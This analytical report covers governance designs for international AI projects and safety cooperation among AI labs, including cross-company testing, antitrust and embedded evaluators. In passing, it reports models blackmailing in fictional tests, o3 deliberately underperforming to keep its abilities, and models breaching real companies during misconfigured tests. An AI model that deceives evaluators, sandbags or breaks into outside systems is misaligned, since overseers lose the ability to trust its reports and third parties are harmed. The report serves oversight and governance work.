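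A simple majority is probably enough to choose a director, since the members can replace a bad one and a vacancy would delay the work. According to CERN (2017), its Council appoints the Director-General, approves the programme and budget, and admits new members, while the Director-General manages the laboratory. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* recommends a similar division, in which governments would set the research strategy but stay out of individual programmes, because they would otherwise favour projects that help their own industries.

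New members bring money but dilute existing members' votes. CFG suggests that admission could require a supermajority of all members and a separate supermajority of the founders. This protects the project's original purpose, but it also lets a few founders keep out a competitor.

### Dividing the benefits

Equal access to the model is simple and attractive to small partners, as long as they don't also have to pay equally. Suppose a model costs 70 and would be worth 60 to A, 25 to B and 15 to C, so the three would gain 30 by building it together. If they split the cost equally, each owes about 23, and C refuses because the model is worth only 15 to it. A and B would then owe 35 each, so B refuses too. If they instead pay in proportion to what the model is worth to each of them, they pay 42, 17.5 and 10.5, and all three gain. But only C knows what the model is worth to C, and it can lower its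 payment by understating that value.

Giving members access in proportion to what they pay discourages them from understating their need for the model. If member C claims to need very little, it gets a smaller version of the model or fewer hours of use. Restricting C's access is wasteful, because giving it a full copy would cost the others nothing. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) would allow either approach, with members sharing some licences equally and receiving others according to their contributions.

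Revenue shares let C use the whole model while A, which paid more, gets more of the income. They suit companies and investors, but they won't give a state a reason to join if it wants the model for its schools and hospitals and earns nothing from sales there. Members may also argue about what counts as revenue. The chip company (E), for example, could bundle the model with its processors and record the profit as chip sales.

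Partners also need licences for the project's results and for the knowledge each partner brought in (its "background"). In EU research projects, partners generally let one another use background free of charge for the project's work, and on fair and reasonable terms when they need it to exploit the results. Without such a rule, E could supply software that the finished model depends on and then charge whatever it wanted for a licence. But if the rule is too generous to the other partners, E will withhold its best software.

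Abecassis and colleagues point out that licences protect AI know-how poorly because leading laboratories rely mainly on trade secrets instead of patents. A patent holder can sue anyone who keeps using an invention after the licence ends, but engineers who learned a trade secret under a licence will still know it afterwards.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, applied several of these rules to a commercial technology that also mattered to governments and armies. The United States could have built a satellite network alone, but it chose to share one. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it did so because it wanted a quick victory in the space race and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to stop AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building a private network that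 served mainly rich countries.

In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. COMSAT managed the system and bought the satellites from other companies, while a committee of the members voted on important matters.

Intelsat based each country's votes on its expected use of the satellites, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres counted, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share. Forethought says that share started at 60.1% and had a guaranteed minimum of 50.5%. New members could receive at most 17% of the votes in total, and the founders' shares shrank proportionally. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because cutting 60.1% by 17%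 leaves 49.9%, which is below the guaranteed minimum. Histories of Intelsat usually give the starting share as 61%, which would leave 50.6%.

The United States could pass ordinary decisions alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5% of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the additional share required fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia could then supply it together without any European votes.

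The Banzhaf index of voting power shows how much this deadline mattered. The calculation assumes that the Europeans, who had negotiated as a bloc, also voted as one, and that the other three allies formed a second bloc. For the first 60 days, the United States and Europe each had half the power and the other three had none. After that, Europe's power fell to 20%, although it had as many votes as before, while the United States had 60% and the other three shared 20%. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because they could all predict the result of a vote.

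Members put in capital, paid for the service they used and received a return on their investment. They also got free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to run their own ground stations. Contracts went to members' companies in proportion to each member's investment, but only if the companies were competitive on price and quality. This was a milder version of ESA's return rule.

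Tying ownership to use also reduced arguments about prices. Suppose running the satellites costs 10 a year and members pay 30 in fees, leaving 20 to distribute. A member with 10% of both the use and the shares pays 3 and gets back 2, for a net cost of 1. If fees double to 60, it pays 6 and gets back 5, so its net cost is still 1. A member with 30% of the shares and 10% of the use would want fees as high as possible.

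The interim agreements committed the members to negotiate permanent ones, and the negotiations lasted from February 1969 to February 1973. The permanent agreements capped the American vote at 40%, however much the country used the system, so the United States could no longer pass anything alone. COMSAT stopped managing the system after a transition that lasted until 1979, and regional satellite systems became easier to set up.

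The United States had expected its influence to decline but thought early control was worth having. It used that control to choose geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and need simpler ground stations than the satellites AT&T had planned. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, five years after the first agreements. Domestic and regional satellites and undersea fibre-optic cables later took some of its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

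### An Intelsat for advanced AI

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that any international project to build AGI must appeal to the United States, and that Intelsat shows how to do this. The United States would get money and researchers from its allies, and a more secure supply of chips. Its allies would get access to the technology and some influence over it, which they would lack if US companies or the US government built AGI alone. A small group could start under an interim agreement and leave the hardest questions for later.

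Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a concrete plan, while acknowledging that its details are almost certainly wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would contract the work to one or more AI companies, and members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless it gave approval. Other countries and large companies could buy shares, but only countries could vote.

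The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, mainly those that don't train frontier models without permission, and 23% would be for sale. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing weights or deploying a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

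The two-thirds vote threshold may restrain the United States less than it seems to. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity could carry votes, so the American 52% would be 67.5% of the votes, just over two-thirds. The same would be true at the start, before the project had sold any of the 23%. Unless the threshold counts equity without votes, only the requirement that six of the nine founders agree would prevent the United States from deciding alone. Forethought's draft treaty text mentions the two-thirds threshold but not that requirement.

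Stopping a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently decide that alone too. The other founders would have a different protection, since half the computing would be outside the United States and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The plan would also split the encrypted weights among the founders if that proves technically feasible. But half the computing would still be in the United States, which would have physical access to it, and that access makes split keys easier to defeat.

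Profits would be divided in proportion to investment, except for the 10% reserved for countries in good standing. Half of that would be split equally among those countries and half according to population. If every country qualified, India would get a little under 1% of the equity, and a very small country about 0.03%. Countries in good standing could also buy access to the models and trade in AI products. These benefits are partly a reward for not racing, and a country confident in its own AI industry might well turn them down.

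The comparison with satellites is weak, partly because all the parties in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink, which made the promise to renegotiate easy to believe. The draft treaty promises permanent terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. If AGI widened the American lead, the allies would have less bargaining power just when they needed it. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage.

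Satellite service is also easy to cut off, unlike access to a model once its weights have been copied. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought a multilateral project might be unable to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable. Armed forces could keep classified traffic on separate satellites, but AI's civilian and military uses are harder to separate.

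Allies have more to bargain with in AI than they had in satellites. The United States needed little foreign technology for its satellites, but it relies on the Netherlands and Taiwan for advanced chips. This gives the United States more reason to make a deal and the allies more reason to hold out for a better one.

### Five other designs

Some proposals would go much further than Intelsat. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single laboratory for the whole world and a ban on advanced AI development anywhere else. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposes a "CERN for AI" that would merge leading efforts step by step. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies. CFG and Abecassis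 and colleagues propose projects that would work alongside private developers instead of replacing them.

| Proposal | Members | Legal form | Release and safety stops | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, from Hausenloy and colleagues | Any state that signs, perhaps led by the US and China | Treaty organisation | Checks results before release and stops building if safety is unproven; no voting rule | Shared fairly among signatories |
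| Brundage | A small but growing coalition of companies and countries | Undecided | Members agree a safety plan before scaling; weights leave only after visible decisions by many people | Smaller versions of the models for the whole world |
| Belfield | The US, its allies and companies | Public-private partnership | Regulators could approve releases after independent tests and halt runs that break the rules | Access to advanced chips; wide sharing |
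| CFG | EU and associated states, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada | EU Joint Undertaking | A board of member states approves major scaling and release | Open models at first, then licences, then paid access |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized "bridge powers" | Left to the founders | Left to the founders | Licences shared equally or by contribution |

MAGIC would make racing illegal, but each country would gain most by continuing while all the others stopped. Staying out therefore becomes more attractive as more countries join. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility and the rules needed to enforce the ban. They suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> calculations for a training run, and Belfield estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used twenty times that. A ban at that level would now have to cover many more developers than the few American companies Hausenloy and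 colleagues had in mind.

Signatories would also have trouble seeing what research their money was funding, because MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper that restates the plan, proposes letting innovation go ahead once world leaders and AI experts have determined that it is safe and beneficial. The leaders and experts would need a rule for what happens when they disagree.

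Brundage puts security first, followed by safety, capability and distribution. If the partners pooled their best methods before securing their computers, thieves could take them all at once. The difficulty is getting the leading company to join, since it would give up its lead early and wait years for its share of the benefits. Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that addresses feasibility, especially corporate and national incentives.

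Brundage also suggests testing whether the project can divide its technical secrets among separate teams, so that a defector can take only some of them. But partners that can't see one another's work will find it harder to tell who is contributing, and he concedes that too much separation could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project.

Belfield's partnership would give its members a stronger reason to stay. Under a companion agreement, countries without certified AI regulation couldn't import advanced chips. But American companies design most of those chips, so this incentive would also leave allies open to hold-up by Washington. Belfield would begin with a pilot project, scale up investment based on the results, and later add the remaining projects. A pilot is a good way to find out which partners deliver before anyone commits billions.

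CFG has the most developed plan for governing a project without the United States. It would set the project up as a Joint Undertaking, an EU body for public-private research. EuroHPC, another Joint Undertaking, was operating ten months after it was proposed. Votes on the project's board could depend partly on investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would have to approve any significant scaling, so a deadlock would leave the model as it is, which is the safer default.

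The board would consist only of political representatives, with independent experts advising them on release and safety. CFG argues that AI is already political and that a neutral-looking board would only hide the influence of governments. At CERN, by contrast, each member also sends a scientific delegate. An association of European AI laboratories considers this one of the reasons for CERN's success, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*.

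CFG's governance plan also prepares for events that the founding contract can't foresee. It would set triggers for extra checks in advance, such as a dangerous new capability. The board could expel members that pass on technology without permission, or suspend their votes. Free riding is harder for CFG to solve because it would publish its early models openly, so governments would have to fund the project mainly for the laboratory, skills and businesses it creates at home.

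Abecassis and colleagues leave the choice between licensed, hosted and open models to the founders. This makes it easier to attract initial support, but a state can't estimate what membership is worth until it knows what it will receive. One founder could join expecting licence income and another expecting open release, and they would discover the conflict after both had paid. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that members with different interests would find it harder than a single state to withhold technology from others. That depends on the voting rule, because if release needs unanimity, one reluctant member can withhold the model from everyone.

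### Objections to a joint laboratory

Many critics doubt that a consortium of governments could keep up with AI companies. In *Prioritizing International AI Research*, Frazier argues from CERN's history that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. Frazier prefers a body like the UN's climate panel that would regularly bring experts together to assess AI's capabilities and risks.

Supporters reply that governments needn't vote on daily work, and that Intelsat's members signed their interim agreements within two years of the American law that started the process. But Intelsat's leader, the United States, could have gone ahead alone, which put pressure on the other members to agree. A group of middle powers has no such leader, and the European Future AI Initiative launched late.

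A joint project could also become another competitor in the race. Brundage and Hausenloy et al. give the best answer to this concern, which is that a project that absorbs its rivals can slow down for safety without being overtaken. But that answer fails if the main rivals stay out, and they probably would stay out of a European or middle-power project. Abecassis et al. hope that a responsible project would push other developers to behave better as they compete for researchers, which is possible but speculative.

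Forethought's plan would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, in return for a bigger lead and more freedom to pause later. If the ban on outside training failed, the project would have sped up the race without gaining that freedom.

Concentrating AI development in one project would also concentrate power. Forethought lists abuse of power and reduced innovation among the drawbacks of such a project compared with regulated private companies. It thinks a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than one country acting alone, because each member will demand protection from the others. This is a good argument against a purely American project, but it is much weaker if one member has 52% of the votes. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than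 ten laboratories with separate scientific leadership, although this would make security harder.

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that inspection would do more for safety than a shared laboratory. It says that the versions of a joint project that would help, such as pausing development and merging all the companies, are probably unrealistic, so governments should instead agree on red lines and then set up inspectors modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The argument assumes that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, and that more research would help less.

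Inspection can also come late. The IAEA began work in 1957 but did not take a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons until 1968, according to *Lit review of some international organisations*. Hausenloy and colleagues write that testing a finished model may be too late if dangerous abilities appear during training, though inspectors with access to data centres could check earlier.

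Inspection is probably the better investment for a country that mainly fears other countries' models. It costs far less than a frontier laboratory and covers the companies that build the most capable systems. It does much less for a country that fears losing access to those systems, because inspection doesn't provide a model if the seller refuses to supply one.

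## Joint testing among rival AI companies

Inspectors need to know how advanced AI models fail, and many of the people who know this best work for the inspected company's competitors. Joint testing among rivals uses their expertise. But a competitor may also want to copy the model or damage its reputation, so the inspected company has good reason to show as little as possible.

### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

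In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each used the other's public API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. Each company also relaxed some safety filters outside its models that would have interfered with the tests.

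*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's side of the exercise, in which it tested both companies' models. One copy of Claude played simulated users in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, and another scored the results. No model from either company was egregiously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. In a separate set of fictional scenarios, o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

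OpenAI (2025) reports that both Claude models and o3 scored perfectly on a test of guarding a password. The Claude models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, less well than o3 and o4-mini did. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more errors. OpenAI also ran 13 scenarios that tempted models to deceive, 100 times each. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of deception, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

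Neither company presents these results as a ranking. Anthropic used software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using it in about 6% of transcripts. OpenAI had developed nearly all its deception scenarios against its own smaller models, so the scenarios were probably better at finding weaknesses in OpenAI's models than in Anthropic's. OpenAI's automatic grader also marked some safe answers as failures, more often for Claude, and OpenAI's staff thought this explained most of the gap on one jailbreak test. Still, each company published results favorable to its competitor, which makes the reports more believable.

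### How an exchange can look open and reveal little

A company can look cooperative by offering a model that it is about to replace. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Anthropic's tests but before the reports came out, so the reports did not cover OpenAI's newest model. Testing before release would be much more useful, but a competitor would learn what is coming and roughly when.

The form of access matters as much as the choice of model. A tester using an API sees a model's answers but not its training data or how the company uses the model internally. Anthropic couldn't run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text, while OpenAI quoted Opus 4's reasoning at length. Such reasoning can show whether a wrong answer was deliberate. In one of OpenAI's own tests, o3 planned to get questions wrong because it had been led to believe that a high score would make it lose some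 of its abilities.

Each company chose the tests it ran on the other's models, which was sensible because a developer that chooses its own tests can avoid the areas where its models are weakest. But a tester may withhold its best tests, because they reveal what it worries about in its own models and a competitor could train a model to pass them. Bowman and colleagues say that Anthropic ran a selection of its strongest tests, but nobody outside the company can check that.

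The two companies exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. Advance review helps catch mistakes such as the software errors above. It also lets the developer ask for kinder wording, and the tester has a motive to agree because the developer is also reporting on the tester's models. A contract could let the developer correct facts and remove dangerous details by a fixed deadline, and let the tester publicly object to any removal.

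Finally, someone has to act on a serious finding. The models tested in 2025 had already been released, so no finding could delay their release. For a test before release, the contract would have to specify who receives a warning, how soon they must reply, and when the tester may tell a government or the public. Without such terms, a developer can ignore the warning and release the model.

A rival's written warning also creates legal risk for the developer that receives it. Elon Musk argued that a company would face enormous liability if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*). This risk could lead a developer to fix the fault, or to avoid tests that produce warnings. Developers have reason to worry about liability. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described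 the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### What reciprocity can and cannot do

Suppose a thorough test takes staff time worth 3 units and finds a fault that is worth 10 units to the developer to fix. If two companies test each other thoroughly and report the results privately, each nets 7. A company that tests carelessly while its partner tests thoroughly nets 10, but the partner can respond by testing less thoroughly next time. The prospect of future exchanges therefore gives both companies a reason to test thoroughly.

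If the companies publish their findings and the embarrassment lowers each company's payoff by 6, each gains only 1 overall. If it lowers the payoff by 8, each loses 1 and would rather not take part. They could also keep the exchange going by testing gently, but the public would learn very little from the two reassuring reports that resulted. Reciprocity therefore encourages the companies to be candid with each other but discourages them from being candid with anyone else.

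Delaying publication may help, because a fault is less embarrassing once the developer has fixed it. Companies are harder to satisfy when one has more to lose than the other. If one sells mainly to banks and hospitals, a bad report could cost it far more than it would cost its partner, and it will want reports to be kept private or not written at all.

### The second exchange that apparently fell through

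In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on a possible second exchange. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), a legally binding agreement would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, provided neither retained data from the tests.

Both Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as continuing. Two days later, Ehsan wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. He relied on a podcast's summary, which is weak evidence, but the past tense in The Information's headline fits his version better. Either way, the extension would have been modest, since it again covered only models already on sale.

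Fear of copying is a plausible obstacle to joint testing. Ehsan points out that a tester with API access can collect the outputs needed for distillation. Relations between OpenAI and Anthropic were already tense on this subject. Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests.

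A safety test can be run without giving a rival enough of a model's outputs to make copying it worthwhile. The main part of Anthropic's 2025 test produced roughly 26,000 replies per model, if the published counts are for each model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, about 600 times as many. The smallest of the three campaigns involved only about 150,000 exchanges, about six times as many as the test, so the comparison is less reassuring than the total suggests. A cap on requests would probably remove most of the risk.

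The proposed ban on retaining data would leave the tester without evidence if the developer disputed a finding, because the tester would have deleted its transcripts. A neutral third party could keep the transcripts instead, much as an escrow agent keeps source code.

Even bitter rivals can agree to contracts when both want the business. OpenAI planned to stop supplying its models to a coding tool owned by Musk's SpaceX because it doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms. In December 2026 it agreed to continue, with stronger protections on the use of its models' outputs, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Rivals have less incentive to agree to mutual safety testing because, unlike that deal, it mostly uncovers problems rather than bringing in revenue.

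Bowman and colleagues expected close exchanges to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and testers know their own models best. They thought releasing test materials openly would reach more developers. Petri, an open-source auditing tool listed on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, is one example. Open release needs no contract between rivals, but it gives outsiders no extra access to unreleased models, and developers can train against a public test.

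### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws in frontier models, along with ways to fix them
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
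- model capabilities that could cause large-scale harm

Sharing a warning is much easier than opening a model to a competitor, and one warning can help five other companies. The sender also controls what it reveals. The Forum's February 2026 report is the members' account of their own cooperation, so it can show that they have a channel and use it, but not what they decided not to send. A company that shares ten small flaws and hides a serious one will look more open than a company that shares the only flaw it found, a serious one. An independent auditor could check for this by comparing a sample of each member's internal incident records with its messages to the Forum.

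In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about rivals, particularly in China, that were copying their models' outputs. This kind of cooperation is easier because the members have a common adversary. Suppose a copier would do 4 units of harm to each of the three companies, and sending a warning does 1 unit of harm to the sender. If the warning stops the copier, it spares the sender 4 units and the other two companies a total of 8. If a company instead reports a flaw in its own model, it may suffer 8 units of harm from embarrassment, while only the others learn something new.

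Members' success against copying is therefore weak evidence that they would be frank about their own failures. They also have a commercial interest in limiting competition from cheaper rivals. Some of those rivals release open-weight models, which is good for customers even when the developers broke another company's terms of use to build them.

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, but he gave no details, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). The announcement therefore shows little more than a willingness to talk.

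### When rivals share a contractor

Companies that won't give competitors access to their models often hire the same outside testers. This removes some of the commercial conflict, but one contractor's mistake can then affect several developers and third parties who never agreed to a test.

In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered outside companies' computer systems during tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters reported a fourth disclosure in September. Accounts of the Meta and Google incidents named Irregular, an Israeli evaluation firm that has also tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic.

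Anthropic places much of the blame on how the tests were set up. This is fair, because a model told to attack a practice target may have no easy way to tell that the target is real, though a good model would ideally stop once it had signs that it was inside a real company. It is still unclear who should have checked the setup. Naming the evaluation firm doesn't settle this, because even if a contractor builds the test environment, the developer supplies the model, may approve the environment and can usually stop the test.

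Sharing a contractor makes such mistakes more likely to occur together. Suppose each of three developers builds its own test environment, with an independent 5% chance of leaving it open to the internet. All three will be open in about 1 in 8,000 cases. If a single contractor builds all three from one template, and that template has a 5% chance of containing the fault, all three will be open in about 1 in 20 cases. But the contractor could also fix the template for every client after one incident, if its contracts allow it to tell them about the incident.

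A contract should therefore specify verifiable containment requirements. It could require the contractor to block all outside connections by default and a second team to confirm this before each test. Someone with the power to stop the test should watch it live. If a test needs the internet, the contract should list the systems the model may access, with written permission from their owners.

Liability is harder because evaluation firms are small. Suppose a breach would cause damage of 50, and spending 2 on better containment would cut its probability from 10% to 2%. The spending is worthwhile because it reduces the expected damage by 4. But a contractor with assets of only 5 can't lose more than that, so the spending reduces its own expected loss by only 0.4, and it has little financial reason to do it. Developers should carry part of the liability themselves or require enough insurance,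 and an insurer would probably inspect the containment before selling a policy. Fully protecting the contractor from liability would be a mistake because it would have even less reason to be careful.

Notice terms should put the victim first, because a breached company needs to know quickly to secure its systems, whoever was at fault. The contract could require the contractor and the developer each to tell the victim within a day of finding a breach, and to preserve the records. It should also let the contractor warn its other clients about the faulty setup without naming the developer. Otherwise, an ordinary confidentiality clause could forbid that warning, and a second developer might run the same dangerous test.

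### Antitrust law

Competitors risk breaking competition law when they cooperate on safety. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires the challenger to first show substantial harm to competition. The companies can then justify the agreement by arguing that it benefits competition, and the challenger can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

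Safety alone is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defence based on competition itself being unreasonable. A court could easily reject the same argument from AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous.

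The antitrust risk depends a lot on what the companies agree to do. Telling a competitor about a security hole seems fairly low-risk, and so does testing its model if each company then decides alone whether to release. Agreeing that nobody will release a model until it passes a joint test is much riskier, because it could restrict output. An agreement to slow down training is riskier still, though it may matter most for safety.

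The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection. It requires courts to judge a qualifying research venture under the rule of reason. If the partners notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who sues over the notified conduct can recover only actual damages, plus costs, instead of the usual triple damages. The agencies publish the partners' names and the venture's general purpose, so a notified venture can't stay secret.

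The act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information, so a joint testing programme would probably qualify. It excludes exchanges of price or cost information that the research doesn't reasonably require, and most restrictions on what partners do outside the venture. A joint promise to delay releases therefore probably isn't covered.

Companies also have less official guidance than they used to. In December 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Those guidelines included a safety zone for collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of the market, which would have been little help to the leading AI companies. The agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance in 2026, but InfoCom reported that lawyers were still warning in September that coordination between the leading laboratories could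 count as restricting output. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty about antitrust rules was already limiting what the companies shared about copying.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that the US government consider an exemption for safety cooperation, while Lehane thinks none is necessary. Both could be right about different activities. OpenAI hardly needs an exemption to report a vulnerability, but Amodei wants the industry to slow progress on its strongest models, which would be hard to defend under the ordinary rules.

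Congress could write a narrow antitrust exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. A version for AI could cover test results, dangerous capabilities and incidents. Without a new law, companies can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. The department's answer gives them some reassurance, but it covers only the plan they describe, and they may have to redesign their tests every few months.

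A serious argument against loosening antitrust rules is that safety cooperation can hide collusion. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over their cooperation with Daimler on cleaning diesel exhaust. The carmakers had met legitimately to develop the technology, but they also agreed not to compete on cleaning emissions beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the arrangement. AI companies could similarly agree on a modest safety standard and stop trying to beat it.

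The leading companies could also agree on a standard that only rich companies can afford. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, argued that the leaders' calls for stricter safety could preserve their lead by letting them write the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom. Gomez has an interest in the matter because he competes with them, but his argument could still be right. Ehsan similarly objects that cross-testing could become a system in which two dominant companies certify each other.

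An antitrust exemption would be easier to accept with conditions. The companies could publish their agreements and let smaller developers join on equal terms. A government observer could attend meetings, and the exemption could expire after a few years. These conditions would not reliably expose a private understanding between executives, so the usual penalties for fixing prices or dividing customers should still apply.

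### Who pays the evaluator, and where it works

An independent evaluator avoids some of the conflicts between rivals, but only if it can criticise the developer without risking its income. Where an evaluator works doesn't determine who funds it, since one based in a company's offices can be funded by donations, and one that never visits can get all its income from the company.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
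|---|---|---|
| Developer hires and pays | Quick to set up, with a clear contract | A harsh report may lose the next contract |
| Pooled fund pays | No single developer controls the income | Members may underpay or control the fund together |
| Government pays | Access to secret expertise and legal powers | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Evaluator works inside the company | Sees internal models, records and staff | The company controls access, and evaluators may grow too friendly |

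Suppose an evaluation firm earns $2 million a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If an honest but harsh report would cut its chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, issuing that report would reduce its expected income by $4 million. A pooled fund that assigns evaluators at random removes nearly all of that loss.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects what they report. In an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) compared auditors whom the plants chose and paid with auditors who were assigned at random, paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their measurements repeated by inspectors. The second group was 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants they audited then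 polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the central pool. Repeating a pollution reading is also much easier than repeating a judgement about whether a model is deceptive.

A pool for AI evaluation could charge each developer according to its revenue or the compute it uses for training. If membership were voluntary, developers would have an incentive to free-ride by paying too little, and they might choose lenient managers for the fund. The Forum's members helped to create an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million in 2023, which suggests that they can pool money for research grants, but paying outsiders to criticise their own products would be harder.

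In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the same access as its staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access much like that of Anthropic's risk assessors, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

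Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the removed text. CNA, citing Reuters, says that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Unlike METR, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Anthropic's lowest access tier, needs approval to publish.

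Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it has little to lose financially from a harsh report. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has more to lose because it also runs a large business helping clients use Claude. Even if its evaluation team is honest, a damaging report could hurt that business's sales.

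OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November. METR will run two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce, a research non-profit, will spend six weeks checking whether OpenAI's alignment tests miss deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will analyse them during training. It will publish its findings, but ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes it closer to a consultant than an auditor.

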